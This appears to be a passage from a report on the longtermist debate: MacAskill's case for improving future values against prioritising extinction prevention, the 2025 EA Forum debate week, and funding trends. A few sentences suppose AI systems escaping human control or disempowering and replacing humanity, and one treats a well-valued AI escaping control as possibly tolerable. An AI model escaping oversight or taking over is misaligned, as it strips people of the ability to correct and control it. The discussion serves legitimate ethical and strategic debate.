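The most common objection to improving the long-term future by changing a society's values or institutions is that nobody knows how to do it. Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of such changes may fade over time. The effects last only if some lock-in occurs before they fade. MacAskill accepts that lock-in matters here, which is partly why his disagreement with Mogensen about its likelihood is important.

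In the supplement, MacAskill also concedes several practical problems. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but decisions about the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space need laws, and often treaties. Some of these questions will come up only after AI has advanced a great deal, when early work may be irrelevant and AI systems can do more of the thinking. New fields also take years to become useful. He thinks the more neglected areas look comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away, but the AI Futures Project's dates for AGI are sooner than that.

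He is optimistic mainly because AI safety once looked just as hopeless. He was very sceptical about it a decade ago, when there was almost nowhere to work or donate. Since then researchers have found useful projects by working on early versions of the problem. He suggests taking the same approach to improving the long-term future. For example, governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and their decision could set a precedent for other stars. Developers already have to choose what values to give today's AI systems. If they choose well, a later system might produce a decent future even after escaping human control.

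AI safety is an encouraging example, but MacAskill picked it because it worked out. Researchers in that field also at least agreed on what they were trying to avoid. MacAskill thinks giving digital beings rights could protect them from harm, but one commenter noted that even this would leave humans vastly outnumbered and might immediately disempower them. The commenter thought that preventing extinction was often one of the most reliable ways to help people flourish.

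Others distrust attempts to shape the distant future. In the symposium, Tyler John, who advises philanthropists, described such attempts in deliberately cynical terms as "longterm power grabs" by people with a certain set of values. Ozzie Gooen worried that they are close to zero-sum, since 5 percent more of the universe for utilitarian aims means 5 percent less for everyone else. Toby Tremlett, who ran the debate, was uncomfortable because visions of the future that would have seemed fine to him a century ago would probably look bad to him now.

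MacAskill shares some of this worry and says it would be a great mistake to commit to a particular vision today. He would aim for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions carefully while keeping many futures open. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of utopian planning. It also brings his proposal closer to ordinary politics, because people with no interest in the far future also want to stop anyone from seizing absolute power. *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* similarly suggests that as researchers work out the details, their recommendations may look much like everyone else's, though it predicts that some projects will still be key priorities only for longtermists.

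### The debate of March 2025

Five months before the essays came out, the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of debate on much the same question. Readers marked on a scale how strongly they agreed or disagreed that extra effort does more good by making "our" extinction less likely than by improving the futures in which we survive (EA Forum, *Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025). They could change their position during the week.

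The wrap-up post, *Best of*, shows the final vote only as an image and gives no total or average. A total would have been hard to interpret, because voters disagreed about what they were voting on. A footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI. If an AI killed every human and then built its own civilisation, that would not count as extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who thought AI risk deserved the most attention, therefore voted against giving extinction priority. William Kiely found the footnote so far from the ordinary meaning that he ignored it, and agreed fairly strongly with the statement. Tremlett considered changing the footnote during the week so that a takeover by AI without consciousness would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that voters would then have to decide which AI systems have moral value before they could answer.

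The definition of extinction also affected how large a problem people thought it was. Moorhouse, who wrote some of the essays with MacAskill, put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1 percent, because he could hardly imagine a catastrophe that left no survivors, not even AIs. MacAskill put the chance of reaching a point of no return at 1 to 5 percent. Colbourn, who did not think AI successors would matter morally, put the chance of a misaligned superintelligence wiping out life on Earth at about 90 percent without a moratorium.

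In their written reasons, many voters who favoured preventing extinction said they thought it more tractable than improving the long-term future. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Several voters on the other side feared a future full of suffering, and others thought work on better futures was badly neglected. One voter who held a person-affecting view saw little at stake in extinction as such, and would not have considered it a moral catastrophe if humanity died out through falling birth rates. He still supported work to prevent nuclear war, for the sake of people now alive.

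Some people thought the Forum should not have held the debate. jackva argued in *jackva's Quick takes* that few projects clearly serve only one of the two aims, so settling the question would change little. He also thought that weighing extinction against other losses in public would seem out of touch to most people who are trying to do good, and that the movement was repeating its communication mistakes of 2022. His concern was almost the opposite of Barnes's objection that recruiters were hiding their real motives. Open discussion of these trade-offs may put off longtermists' allies, but without it they may not know what they are supporting.

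### Whether money and researchers followed

There is little evidence that funders or researchers moved much effort between these aims in 2025 and 2026, though discussion continued. In March 2026, EA Forum users debated whether a world in which AI goes well for humans will also go well for other sentient beings, a topic described in Tremlett's *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (2026). In April, the Forum republished MacAskill's essays and held a discussion with Moorhouse. On the same day, it listed a new research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing vast future suffering (EA Forum, 2026).

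The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 wanted more resources to go to work on better futures, but they were stating a preference rather than allocating money, and the Transformative AI Fund expected to make few grants of that kind. MacAskill wrote in the supplement that Open Philanthropy would not want to fund many of the areas he recommends, so he advised some readers to build savings or skills for later, when there might be more to fund.

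None of these sources counts grants or staff by aim, so a shift could have happened without appearing in them. Such a count would not be easy, because a single grant to prevent AI takeover could protect people alive today, prevent extinction and improve the values that control the future, and the funder would not have to decide which of these it was paying for.
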